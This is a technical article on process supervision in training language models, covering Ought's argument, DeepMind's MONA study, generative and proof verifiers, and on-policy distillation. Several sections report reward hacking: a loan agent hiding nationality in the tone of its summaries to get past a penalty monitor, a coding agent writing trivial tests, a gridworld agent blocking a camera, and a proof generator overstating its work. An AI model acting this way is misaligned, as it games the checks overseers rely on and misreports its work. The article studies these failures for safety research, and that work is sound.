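Ought's ideal went beyond scoring lines of text to a system made of parts that each do a job a person can understand, with training that judges each part on its own job. To find out whether iron supplements help someone, for example, one part might clarify the question, another search for studies, another check whether each study was a randomised trial, and another write the summary. People could trust the answer because they trusted the steps, much as engineers could trust the James Webb Space Telescope because they understood its modules and deployment plan.

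Outcome-based training optimizes all the parts of a system together for the best final score. Ought worried that developers would reward a stand-in, such as profits or user ratings, because nobody can fully specify a goal like "don't cause side effects we would dislike if we understood them". A capable enough system might find it easier to raise that measure by compromising sensors or corrupting institutions than by doing the job. Ought called process supervision "safety by construction" because it gives the system no outcome measure to game.

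Ought also argued that the outcomes of some important tasks come too late to reward. A developer can't wait 30 years to score a forecast about the long-term effects of a vaccine, but people can judge the reasoning behind it now. This argument still holds, because the rule-based rewards that worked for R1 need a result that a program can check.

A PRM is a much weaker safeguard than the one Ought described. Ought wanted to limit the amount of uninterpretable computation between the points that people can inspect. A PRM scores the steps that one very large network writes, but the computation behind each step remains as opaque as before.

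### Approved text with a forbidden method behind it

OpenAI claimed that process supervision trains a model to write a chain of thought "endorsed by humans" and makes interpretable reasoning more likely. Such endorsement is very useful in mathematics, because if every line of a proof is valid, the theorem is true, however the model came up with the lines. It is less informative about other decisions, since a model can write a sound justification for a decision it made for another reason.

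In *MONA*, for example, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini 1.5 Flash model to handle invented loan applications in two steps. The model first summarised the relevant facts, and a second model penalised any mention or hint of the applicant's nationality. The first model then accepted or rejected the application after seeing only its own summary, and earned a reward of 1 for matching the stored decision and −1 otherwise.

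The researchers rigged the data so that nationality was useful. The stored decision matched the applicant's cash flow in only 70% of cases, but it accepted every Welsh applicant and rejected every English one. An agent that ignored nationality could therefore score at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average.

With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent did far better than that, while its average penalty for mentioning nationality stayed below 0.002 out of 1. It had learned to convey nationality through tone. One applicant was a teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When she was listed as Welsh, the summary noted a "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed only her nationality to English, it described her as having "very little disposable income". Making the same change across the test applications sharply reduced the agent's score, which confirmed that nationality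 was driving its decisions.

This supports the worry about outcome feedback, since rewarding correct decisions taught the agent a method its designers had forbidden. It also weakens the claim about endorsement, because the agent received feedback on its written step too, and that step passed.

However, the penalty did not cause the agent to convey nationality through tone. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty's sign, rewarding mentions of nationality, and the agent still hid it. They think the model already tended to avoid the subject before this training began.

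### Rewarding foresight instead of results

Farquhar and colleagues blame the way reinforcement learning assigns credit. In state s_i, ordinary training favours the action a_i that maximises

$$r(s_i, a_i) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j > i} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\right],$$

where γ discounts later rewards. A summary therefore earns credit for the decision that follows it. Adding step rewards doesn't change this if training still adds up everything to the end of the solution, as the step-reward version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* does. The agent then learns to take steps that look good and also lead to a high final reward, by whatever route.

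Their alternative is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA. It removes the later rewards and maximises

$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i).$$

Here r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. Training optimizes only one step ahead, so any longer-term planning has to come from the overseer's judgement.

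The loan experiment used exactly the same rewards for both methods and changed only the credit. The table shows the credit for three kinds of summary, assuming no discounting and a second step that makes the best use of the summary:

| Summary | Penalty | Decision reward | Credit, ordinary training | Credit, MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| States nationality | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
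| Conveys nationality by tone | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Ordinary training favours the slanted summary, while MONA gives the agent no reason to prefer it to the neutral one. *MONA*, a blog post about the paper by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, reports that the ordinary agent's decisions were almost all correct, while the MONA agent's were about 70% correct, roughly the best possible without using nationality. Changing the applicant's nationality had no effect on the MONA agent's score.

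### What MONA gives up

The missing 30 points were no loss here, since the agent could earn them only by breaking the rule. But MONA also discards good strategies that the overseer fails to foresee. In 2016 AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would have had little chance of learning that move. The method can still improve on its overseer to some extent. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, if the approval accurately reflects how well an expert could expect to do after each action, MONA does at least as well as imitating that expert.

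MONA sometimes only appears to reduce performance. In a second experiment, the agent wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. When asked to sort a list, the ordinary agent wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and then wrote a function that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent scored lower than the ordinary agent on self-written tests but higher on separate tests it never saw.

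MONA does not prevent hacks that fit within one step, such as code that recognises each test and returns the expected output. It also depends on the quality of the approval. A third experiment used a small grid where the agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, but could block a camera and push in two. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports, from DeepMind's published data, that ordinary training led to hacking 91.5% of the time, while MONA with perfect approval led to no hacking and produced the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time.

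Heath then tried a learned model as the overseer, which is closer to a PRM. The best run also showed no hacking, but the agent behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. These were pilot runs of at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so too little training may explain much of the shortfall.

In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on existing systems, for which they thought better monitoring was enough. They intended MONA for much more capable systems whose plans people could no longer evaluate.

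### Automatic labels and human endorsement

Requiring that approval not depend on results rules out most cheap ways to label steps. Farquhar and colleagues cite Math-Shepherd among the methods that MONA excludes.

The researchers also tested a similar procedure on the loan applications. They had a frozen model make the decision from the agent's summary and used the result as the approval, instead of judging the summary itself. The agent still trained one step at a time, but it went back to slanting its summaries because the slant influenced the frozen model's decisions. Monte Carlo labels have the same weakness because they also depend on what another model goes on to achieve.

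How much human endorsement a PRM carries therefore depends on its labels:

| Source of step labels | What people have approved |
|---|---|
| Human labellers | the steps in the training sample |
| Model judge | the judge's instructions, and any labels they checked |
| Monte Carlo completions | the stored final answer |
| Implicit PRM | the stored final answer |

PRMs in the last two rows may still be useful for search or training, but their scores are outcome feedback spread over the steps. Model judges fall somewhere in between. Yang and colleagues' human checkers accepted nearly all of o1's step labels, which makes those labels a reasonable form of delegated endorsement.

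A PRM trained on human labels still has to extrapolate to text that no person has read. The PRM that rewarded a policy for writing "Thank you" was trained on PRM800K, whose labellers would hardly have endorsed that as a solution. Training a policy on a PRM's scores therefore rewards what the PRM scores highly, which can differ greatly from what people would endorse.

### The negative alignment tax

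An alignment tax is the performance a developer loses by choosing a safer method. OpenAI worried that any such tax would discourage developers from adopting safer methods, because they are under pressure to deploy their most capable models. It reported that process supervision had a negative tax, "at least in the math domain", and hoped this would lead more developers to use it. It said nobody knew how far the result would extend beyond mathematics.

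OpenAI's best-of-N comparison leaves out the price of the labels and doesn't cover training a policy, where the safety benefit was supposed to arise. If DeepSeek was right that PRMs weren't worth their computation in large-scale training, process supervision has a positive alignment tax in such training, at least on problems with checkable answers.

A positive alignment tax doesn't make step feedback less safe, but it removes the commercial reason to adopt it. Developers would then need to know how much safety step feedback adds, which neither Ought nor OpenAI measured.

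Ought had anticipated this problem. It wrote that training a whole system on one measure will almost always improve that measure, and it described the history of machine learning as "the bitter lesson of outcomes winning". A reader of Ought's post on the Alignment Forum objected that anyone running a process-based system would be under strong pressure to train it that way too. Ought hoped that problems with early advanced systems would persuade people to switch to process-based systems for the highest-stakes uses, provided that researchers had already worked out how to build them. MONA fits that plan better than OpenAI's announcement does, because its designers accept lower performance from the start.

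### Rewarding reasoning text or leaving it alone

Since 2023, developers have become more wary of rewarding written reasoning at all, because training that shapes the reasoning text can make it less informative about the model. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends that, all else equal, developers "prefer not to train CoTs to 'look nice.'" The forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

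OpenAI had already announced a policy of this kind with o1 in 2024, when it ruled out training the chain of thought to follow user preferences or comply with its policies. Anthropic has treated exposing the reasoning to the reward as a mistake, but has done so more than once. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026) describes how a technical error exposed the reasoning in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and a much smaller error had affected Opus 4.6 earlier. Anthropic seems not to have decided whether it wanted to avoid such training for the older Opus 4.

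Redwood, an AI safety research group, suggests that reading 100 random inputs to the reward function would probably have revealed the larger error. The error affected 8% of episodes, so a random sample of that size would include no example of it only about 0.02% of the time.

DeepSeek took a different approach with R1, whose language and safety rewards both applied to the chain of thought.

These policies are compatible with a narrow form of process supervision. The Frontier Model Forum objects to training the reasoning for purposes other than better outputs and actions, and marking 17 × 4 = 58 as wrong is meant to improve the output. The policies are harder to reconcile with OpenAI's broader hope of rewarding an "aligned chain-of-thought". In 2023 OpenAI wanted to train models to reason in ways people would endorse, but by 2024 it wanted to leave much of the reasoning unshaped so that people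 could learn from reading it.

### What evidence from a deployed model would look like

To show that process supervision made a deployed model safer, a developer would need two versions of the model with the same starting point and similar abilities, one trained with step feedback and the other on outcomes alone. The developer could compare how often each version cheats or breaks rules on realistic tasks, using checks that played no part in training. The comparison should also include interventions, such as changing a loan applicant's nationality, because the loan summaries show that reading the reasoning isn't enough. Usage records could show whether any difference lasted after release.

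None of the works that make the safety case includes such a comparison. Ought offered an argument, OpenAI tested selecting among mathematics solutions, and DeepMind's MONA experiments used settings designed so that hacking would increase reward. DeepMind's 2022 study did find fewer reasoning errors in policies that had imitated worked solutions, but only on grade-school problems.

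## 2025–2026: verifiers that write out their checks and grade whole proofs

There are mathematical reasons, apart from safety, to judge reasoning as well as results. Checking only the final answer rewards unsound solutions that happen to end correctly, which Qwen had found to be common on very hard problems. It also can't grade a proof, which has no final answer to compare. In 2025 and 2026, several groups trained models to write out a check of the reasoning before scoring it, and DeepSeek used one of its models to provide the reward in training.

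### Right answers with no derivation

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on outcome rewards and had annotators study the right answers it reached by unsound reasoning. They found six kinds:

| Kind | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked conditions | dividing by x without checking that x is not zero | 34 |
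| Numerical coincidence | cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Generalising from a few cases | testing n = 1, 2 and 3, then concluding "for all n" | 21 |
| Miracle Steps | writing x = 1003 after confused steps that don't lead to it | 21 |
| Unproven assumptions | assuming that a triangle is equilateral | 18 |
| Errors that don't matter | finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

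One problem asks for every pair of functions f and g that satisfies an equation. After two failed guesses, the model states the correct pair, f(n) = n and g(n) = 1, and checks it only for n = 1.

To see where such answers come from, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without reasoning and looked at its 64 most probable answers. These included the right one for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. On AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, 64 different random guesses would include it 6.4% of the time. The model's 64 answers included the right one for 83% of problems with Miracle Steps and 63% of the other kinds, so they suspect that the model had memorised many of the answers, though they acknowledge that the evidence is only correlational.

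Stronger models also reached correct answers through unsound reasoning. On 32 questions where all of the small model's correct answers had relied on unsound reasoning, so did 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25. These rates are probably higher than usual because of how the questions were selected.

The proposed remedy is a Rubric Reward Model. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a marking scheme for each problem and uses it to score sample solutions from 0 to 10. A 4-billion-parameter model then learns to predict those scores, and its score replaces the answer check as the reward.

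With this reward, the policy found at least one sound solution in 1,024 attempts for 62.6% of AIME 2024 problems, up from 26.7%. Soundness has to be checked because 1,024 random guesses would include the correct AIME answer about 64% of the time. Across the benchmarks, Miracle Steps fell from 175 cases to 50. Errors that don't matter rose from 67 to 118, which the researchers attribute to longer derivations.

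Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the marking schemes, supplied the training scores and judged which solutions were sound. Using the same model for all three could have favoured the new method, but a comparison with expert judgements showed no such bias.

The Rubric Reward Model was also better than a PRM at spotting unsound solutions with right answers, with an F1 of 0.69 against 0.38 for ReasonFlux-PRM, though it had the advantage of a marking scheme for each problem. It gives one score per solution, so it judges the process without identifying which step is wrong.

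### Writing the check before the verdict

A generative verifier writes out its check before giving a score, which *A Survey of Process Reward Models* summarises as "think", then "judge". For Bea's wrong line, 5x = 6x − 7, an ordinary PRM might output only 0.1, while a generative verifier would write that 2 × (−7) is −14 and then give the verdict "incorrect".

It can still produce a numerical score. If v_t is the written check of step t, the score is the probability that the model's next word is "Yes":

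$$r_t = P(\text{Yes} \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_t, v_1, \ldots, v_t)$$

Since the checks vary from sample to sample, a developer can generate several and average the scores, which buys accuracy with computation.

*Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) introduced such a verifier, ThinkPRM. A reasoning model wrote checks of solutions in PRM800K, and the researchers kept 1,000 checks in which every verdict matched the human label, using about 8,000 step labels in total. A 14-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on these checks outperformed an ordinary PRM that started from the same model and learned from all 712,000 step labels in their version of the dataset.

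Some of the improvement came from making the checks usable. Before fine-tuning, the models often repeated themselves endlessly or solved the problem instead of checking the solution. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, gained more than 70 F1 points from fine-tuning on the 1,000 examples, far too much to come from better mathematics alone.

In *GenPRM*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) added code to the verifier's checks. For each step, the verifier writes an analysis and a short program, runs the program, and uses the output in its verdict. To label the training data, they divided the completer's success rate after a step by its rate before, and labeled the step good if the ratio was at least 0.8. A step that lowers the rate from 0.55 to 0.30 has a ratio of about 0.55 and is labeled bad, although an ordinary hard label would count it as good. Like Qwen, they then applied consensus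 filtering, which removed about 51% of the data.

GenPRM, which writes out its reasoning, scored 75.2 on ProcessBench with one check per step and 80.5 with eight. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the same data without written reasoning scored 60.0. Most of the gain came from the written analysis rather than the code, since a version without code reached 78.8 with eight checks.

The main drawback is the length of the checks. ThinkPRM's checks ran to between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens, often longer than the solution, so a generative verifier can easily take more compute to run than the policy. Khalifa and colleagues also found that once their verifier had marked one step as incorrect, it became more likely to reject later ones.

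### Step checking learned from outcomes

TIPS, the method in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, trains a verifier without the step labels that ThinkPRM and GenPRM still needed. The verifier writes out its thoughts on a solution, labels every step, and predicts whether the solution is correct overall. The reward is 1 if the overall prediction is right and 0 otherwise, regardless of the step labels. GRPO then reinforces the whole response, so careful checking is reinforced if it leads to better predictions.

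With only 3,200 labelled solutions, this raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model from 60.3 to 85.2 on ProcessBench:

| Verifier | Source of training labels | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| ThinkPRM, 14B | people | 59.1 |
| GenPRM, 7B, one check | completions and a model judge | 75.2 |
| Qwen PRM, 72B | completions and a model judge | 78.3 |
| GenPRM, 7B, eight checks | completions and a model judge | 80.5 |
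| TIPS, 4B | outcomes only | 85.2 |
| o1-mini, prompted | none | 87.9 |

Written thoughts were essential. Another 4-billion-parameter model gained 13.9 points from TIPS when it wrote them and 0.7 when it gave only labels.

The paper includes a bound that explains when the method should work. Let Z be the thoughts, Y the true step labels, D the true outcome, and R what the model has worked out before it starts writing. If the model's prediction is wrong with probability P_e, then

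$$I(Z; Y \mid R) \geq H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y, R).$$

The left side is the information that the thoughts carry about the steps. The right side is the initial uncertainty about the outcome, minus both a penalty for wrong predictions and the uncertainty that would remain if every step label were known. With 1 bit of initial uncertainty, a 5% error rate and 0.1 bits remaining, the thoughts must carry at least 0.61 bits about the steps.

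Solutions like Carl's, which reach the right answer through wrong steps, increase the remaining uncertainty. The bound also doesn't guarantee that the model turns the information in its thoughts into correct labels. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct kept getting better at predicting outcomes while its ProcessBench score peaked early and then fell. Gains were also smaller, averaging 2.5 to 5.4 points, on tasks where a model uses tools over several turns, since such tasks can fail without any single step being clearly wrong.

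Khalifa and colleagues had found the opposite about outcome labels. Keeping every written check whose final verdict was right gave them almost twice as many examples but a much worse verifier. This may be because they selected examples only once, so checks that reached the right verdict by luck stayed in the data, whereas TIPS samples new checks throughout training, which lets the effect of luck average out.

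### How DeepSeek trained a proof grader

DeepSeek applied written checks to proofs in November 2025. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, collected 17,503 contest problems that ask for a proof, had a model write proofs, and had mathematicians grade a sample of them:

- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof
- 0.5 for a proof with sound overall logic but minor errors or missing details
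- 0 for a proof with a fatal error or a critical gap

The verifier reads a problem and a proof, describes any faults and gives a grade. If the experts' grade is s and the verifier's is s′, its reward is

$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|,$$

provided that the response has the right format.

This reward does not depend on whether the verifier describes the faults correctly. Suppose a proof has a fatal gap in its fifth line. A verifier that wrongly objects to the second line but gives the correct grade of 0 still earns the full reward, so it can learn to invent faults. Rewarding a model only for its final answer has the same weakness, because bad reasoning can reach a right answer.

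DeepSeek's solution was meta-verification, in which a model checks the verifier's analysis. Experts graded a set of analyses by whether the faults were real and justified the grade. A meta-verifier learned to predict these grades, and its score R_meta became a factor in the verifier's reward:

$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs held out from training, and the verifier's grades stayed as accurate as before. However, these quality scores came from the meta-verifier, which had also supplied the reward for improving them, so expert ratings of the analyses would be stronger evidence.

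### Rewarding a model for admitting its mistakes

The model that writes proofs, which DeepSeek calls the generator, initially earned the verifier's grade. But when DeepSeek asked it to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. DeepSeek therefore rewarded the self-assessment too:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot (0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_Z)$$

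R_Y is the verifier's grade for the proof. R_Z is the reward for the self-assessment, which multiplies the accuracy of the generator's own grade by the meta-verification score for its analysis. If an honest analysis scores 1 and one that overlooks the faults scores 0, the rewards are:

| Verifier's grade | Generator's own grade | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.38 |
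| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Admitting a fault always pays better than hiding it, and fixing it pays better still.

DeepSeek trained the verifier and the generator in alternation with GRPO. A better generator makes subtler mistakes, so the verifier needed new labels each time. DeepSeek produced these automatically by running the verifier many times on each new proof and using meta-verification to check the faults it reported. A proof received the lowest grade that any analysis gave it if meta-verification confirmed enough of the analyses with that grade, and it received a 1 if meta-verification confirmed none of the reported faults. DeepSeek discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds this procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgement.

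For the hardest problems, DeepSeek added a large search. It started with 64 proofs of each problem and 64 analyses of each proof, and the generator then used the analyses to revise the best proofs. The search ran for up to 16 rounds, or until a proof passed all 64 checks. If a single check has a 10% chance of catching a flaw, 64 independent checks will all miss it about 0.1% of the time, but repetition doesn't help with a flaw that the verifier cannot detect.

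Experts graded the final proofs. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest in which the best human score was 90. These results reflect both training and search, so they don't show how much the learned reward contributed.

### Is this a PRM?

With DeepSeekMath-V2, DeepSeek returned to judging the steps of a proof, as people had wanted PRMs to do, but without rewarding each step separately. The verifier gives the whole proof one grade, which GRPO applies equally to every token. It also differs from a usual ORM because it learned from grades for rigour rather than from final answers.

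That choice avoids the first of DeepSeek's January 2025 objections, that steps are hard to define, because nobody has to divide the proof into steps. The verifier can flag a faulty line, a faulty paragraph or an omission.

DeepSeek addressed the second objection, about labels, more directly. A mathematician gives each proof one of three grades instead of marking every line. Confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one, and this made automatic labelling good enough to replace human graders, at least on contest problems.

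The third objection was that a learned reward is prone to hacking and takes a lot of resources to retrain. DeepSeek retrained the verifier in every round anyway. The generator could still earn reward for proofs with faults that the verifier misses, especially since each generator started as a copy of the verifier and may miss the same faults. The experts' grades for the contest proofs suggest that hacking was not severe. DeepSeek also had more reason to accept the risk for proofs, because no answer check was available.

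### Proofs that a program can check

A program can grade a proof without a learned scorer if the proof is written in a formal language such as Lean. Each step is then an instruction that the program checks against the rules of logic, and it accepts the proof only if every step is valid. A single pass therefore checks both the outcome and the process, and would reject a solution like Carl's. Formal systems were also competitive in contests. Shao and colleagues note that the formal system Seed-Prover solved five of the six problems at the same IMO.

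The guarantee covers only the formal text, so if someone translates the theorem wrongly, Lean will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Translating ordinary solutions is also difficult. Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving*, had language models translate whole solutions into Coq, a language similar to Lean, to find out which contained errors. This gave the right verdict for only 2% to 7% of solutions, presumably because most translations failed. They got 92% to 96% right with a simpler language of their own and a model that called algebra and logic programs to check each statement.

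Another option is to use formal tools only to make training labels. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, labelled 40,000 steps with the logic solver Z3 and the proof checker Isabelle. Suppose the premises are A, "A implies B" and "B implies C", and a model reasons as follows:

1. From A and "A implies B", conclude B.
2. From B and "A implies B", conclude C.

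The solver checks whether each step's premises could be true while its conclusion is false. This is impossible for step 1, which is therefore correct, but possible for step 2, which is wrong even though C follows from the original premises. The check catches right conclusions with wrong justifications, which sampled completions would usually miss.

PRMs trained on these labels improved at judging ordinary mathematics, although all the training data was formal. On ProcessBench, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's AUROC, which measures how well its scores separate right steps from wrong ones, rose from 75.9 to 85.8. Accuracy in choosing among seven solutions rose much less, from 64.8% to 66.2% on four sets of mathematics problems.

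*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, October 2026) extended the idea to proofs in ordinary language. Claude models wrote each proof as a series of sentences, each paired with a Lean step, without seeing whether Lean accepted the steps. The first step that Lean rejected counted as the first error, unless a second model judged that only the syntax was wrong. This produced 152,005 step labels on 10,634 proofs.

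Lean's rejections were much less reliable as labels than its acceptances. In an audit of an early version of the data, Claude Opus 5 disputed the label on only 1 of 52 proofs marked correct, but found no error in 20 of 47 marked incorrect. The researchers removed the categories of error that mostly reflected bad translation, but in the two largest categories they kept, Claude considered 13 of 30 flagged steps sound.

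Despite this noise, the labels were often more useful than human ones. The researchers trained the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen model for 500 updates on either LeanPRM or PRM800K, as a generative verifier:

| Test | Before training | PRM800K | LeanPRM | Prompted frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 | 71.7–80.3 |
| Hard2Verify | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 | 81.0–86.0 |
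| IMO-GradingBench | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 | 80.7–85.4 |
| PRMBench | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 | 47.1–48.6 |
| ProcessBench | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 | 79.8–84.9 |

The advantage was large on the two sets of olympiad-level problems, Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench. The human labels were better on ProcessBench, which consists of short solutions like those in PRM800K. Lean and ProcessBench also differ on what counts as an error. Lean rejects any step without a full justification, while ProcessBench accepts a gap that doesn't affect whether the solution is valid.

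## 2025–2026: detailed feedback from teacher models and in agent tasks

DeepSeek's proof grader did not provide feedback finer than one reward per solution, which PRMs were meant to supply. Such feedback is most needed in long tasks, where few attempts succeed. Since 2025, developers have often provided it through on-policy distillation, in which one language model's probabilities are used to score the text another model writes.

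### A teacher's score for every token

Ordinary distillation trains a small model, the student, to imitate text written by a stronger teacher. The student then learns only from situations the teacher gets into. After a mistake that the teacher would never make, it has no training to fall back on. On-policy distillation avoids this by using the student's own text. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, published by an American AI company in October 2025, describes the procedure:

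1. The student, which is the policy here, writes a solution.
2. The teacher reads it and gives the probability it would have assigned to each token at that point. This takes a single pass, because the teacher writes nothing.
3. Each token gets a reward, the teacher's log probability minus the student's:

$$r_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

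4. A reinforcement learning update uses each token's reward as its advantage.

The loss is the average of −r_t over the student's own writing. This is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only when the two models behave identically:

$$\text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{teacher}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\!\left[\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

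Suppose Bea is the student. In her third line, 5x = 6x − 7, she gives the final 7 a probability of 0.4, and the teacher gives it 0.01. The reward for that token is log(0.01/0.4), or about −3.7. Given that line, x = 7 is the obvious conclusion, and if both models give it a probability of 0.9, its reward is zero.

Thinking Machines Lab shows the same pattern in a real example, a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student model treats it as arithmetic, without accounting for the ice melting. The teacher's scores penalise the tokens that start the misguided phrases, but not the wrong final answer, because it is entirely predictable from the preceding text.

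This method scores each token, so it doesn't need a definition of a step. It also doesn't need labels or a separately trained reward model. Its scores resemble those of an implicit PRM, which does require outcome labels.

Padding a solution with trivial tokens doesn't help the model either. The expected reward for a token is never above zero, and Thinking Machines Lab credits each token only with its own reward, so later tokens can't raise the reward for an earlier mistake.

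### How much computation it saves

*Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares the method with reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. Both runs started from the same 8-billion-parameter model, which had already learned to imitate text from larger Qwen3 models:

| Further training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2024, solved at least once in 64 attempts | AIME 2025 | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | 90.0% | 42.8% | – |
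| Reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 90.0% | 55.5% | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4% | 93.3% | 65.5% | 1,800 |

Distillation gave better results with a tenth of the GPU hours. Qwen also argues that distillation widened the range of problems the student could solve, but the rise from 90.0% to 93.3% is one more problem solved out of 30.

The 1,800 hours presumably leave out the teacher's training. Qwen had trained its largest models with GRPO on 3,995 problems with checkable answers, so much of the skill the students learned through distillation came from outcome rewards. Distillation saves the most when one teacher trains many students, and Qwen used it for six smaller models.

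Thinking Machines Lab repeated the distillation with a similar student and raised its AIME 2024 score from 60% to 70% in about 150 updates. It estimated that reaching 70% by imitating more teacher-written solutions would have taken 9 times as much computation if those solutions already existed, and up to 30 times as much if the teacher had to write them. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) treats this work as independent confirmation of Qwen's result. The work does confirm the distillation result, but the reinforcement learning figures it used for comparison were Qwen's own.

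In a second experiment, Thinking Machines Lab ran both methods. It trained a base model with reinforcement learning for 70 updates, then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy matched the teacher in fewer than 10 updates, with 50 to 100 times less computation. This measures how quickly a model can learn a strategy that another has already found. It excludes the computation needed to find the strategy, which Thinking Machines Lab thinks makes up most of the computation used in reinforcement learning.

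The company concludes that process supervision and other detailed rewards could make learning about ten times more efficient. Its evidence supports this when the feedback comes from a good teacher model's probabilities, but a learned PRM is a different and usually less reliable source of feedback.

### What the method requires

The method mainly requires a teacher that is better than the student at the task, and access to that teacher's token probabilities. A developer that already has the strongest model in a field has no such teacher. The student must also have some chance of working the way the teacher does, because only tokens the student generates are scored. Thinking Machines Lab therefore first trained the student by ordinary imitation.

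Thinking Machines Lab calls the reward "unhackable" because a low divergence always means that the teacher assigns the text a high probability. A student can't get a good score for writing "Thank you" in place of a solution unless the teacher would also write it. But probable text isn't always correct, so the student will copy the teacher's mistakes, and the reward will penalise valid lines in a style unfamiliar to the teacher.

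The token-level signal is also surprisingly brittle over long tasks, according to *On Policy Distillation* (2026), a blog summary of a later paper. One likely reason is that the teacher has to judge text increasingly unlike its own. Comparing the teacher and student only on the token the student chose is also noisy. Miles, a training system that LMSYS (2026) describes, can compare the two models' probabilities for several candidate tokens at each position and combine the teacher's scores with rewards from the environment.

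Large developers have adopted on-policy distillation despite these limits. Fu, Huang and colleagues list Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 among the models whose developers report using it or a similar method. Qwen used on-policy distillation again for the smaller Qwen3-VL models (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025), and DeepSeek used it for V4.

### A model that teaches itself

A developer without a stronger teacher can make one by giving the policy extra information. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, introduced a method called SDPO that does this. The model writes a program, for example, and the test environment returns an error message such as "division by zero" with a line number. The same model then rereads its program with the message in its prompt and gives new probabilities for every token. It doesn't write a second program. The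 advantage of a token is

$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

where f is the feedback. In one example, the task is to return all the numbers from 1 to n, and the model's code includes n itself. After the feedback "Don't include n", the probabilities fall at the few tokens responsible and hardly change elsewhere.

On a set of competitive programming problems, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reached 48.8% accuracy with SDPO and 41.2% with an improved version of GRPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many solutions. It can also learn when every attempt fails, because error messages differ even if the rewards are all zero.

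When the environment gives only a right-or-wrong result, SDPO shows the model a successful attempt at the same problem as feedback. Hübotter and colleagues tested this on four sciences and a tool-use task, with two models. After five hours of training, SDPO averaged about 70% and GRPO about 67%. SDPO was ahead in seven of the ten comparisons, but most of its average lead comes from one, chemistry with Olmo3. Without that comparison, the gap is about one point.

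*What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) lists other forms the extra information can take: reference solutions, instructions to be concise, and answers chosen by majority vote, which need no outside supervision. *VASPO* (2026) describes the self-teacher's probabilities and a verifiable reward as complementary signals about the same text.

Giving the teacher information the student never sees can also do harm. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) argues that the student can't properly match predictions that depend on this information, and that trying to can leak it into the student's writing and make long training runs unstable. In the fraction problem, a teacher that has seen the answer might favour writing x = 14 straight away, which would teach the student to guess. The paper proposes using the gap between the teacher's and student's probabilities to set only the size of each token's update, not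 its direction.

### Judging actions

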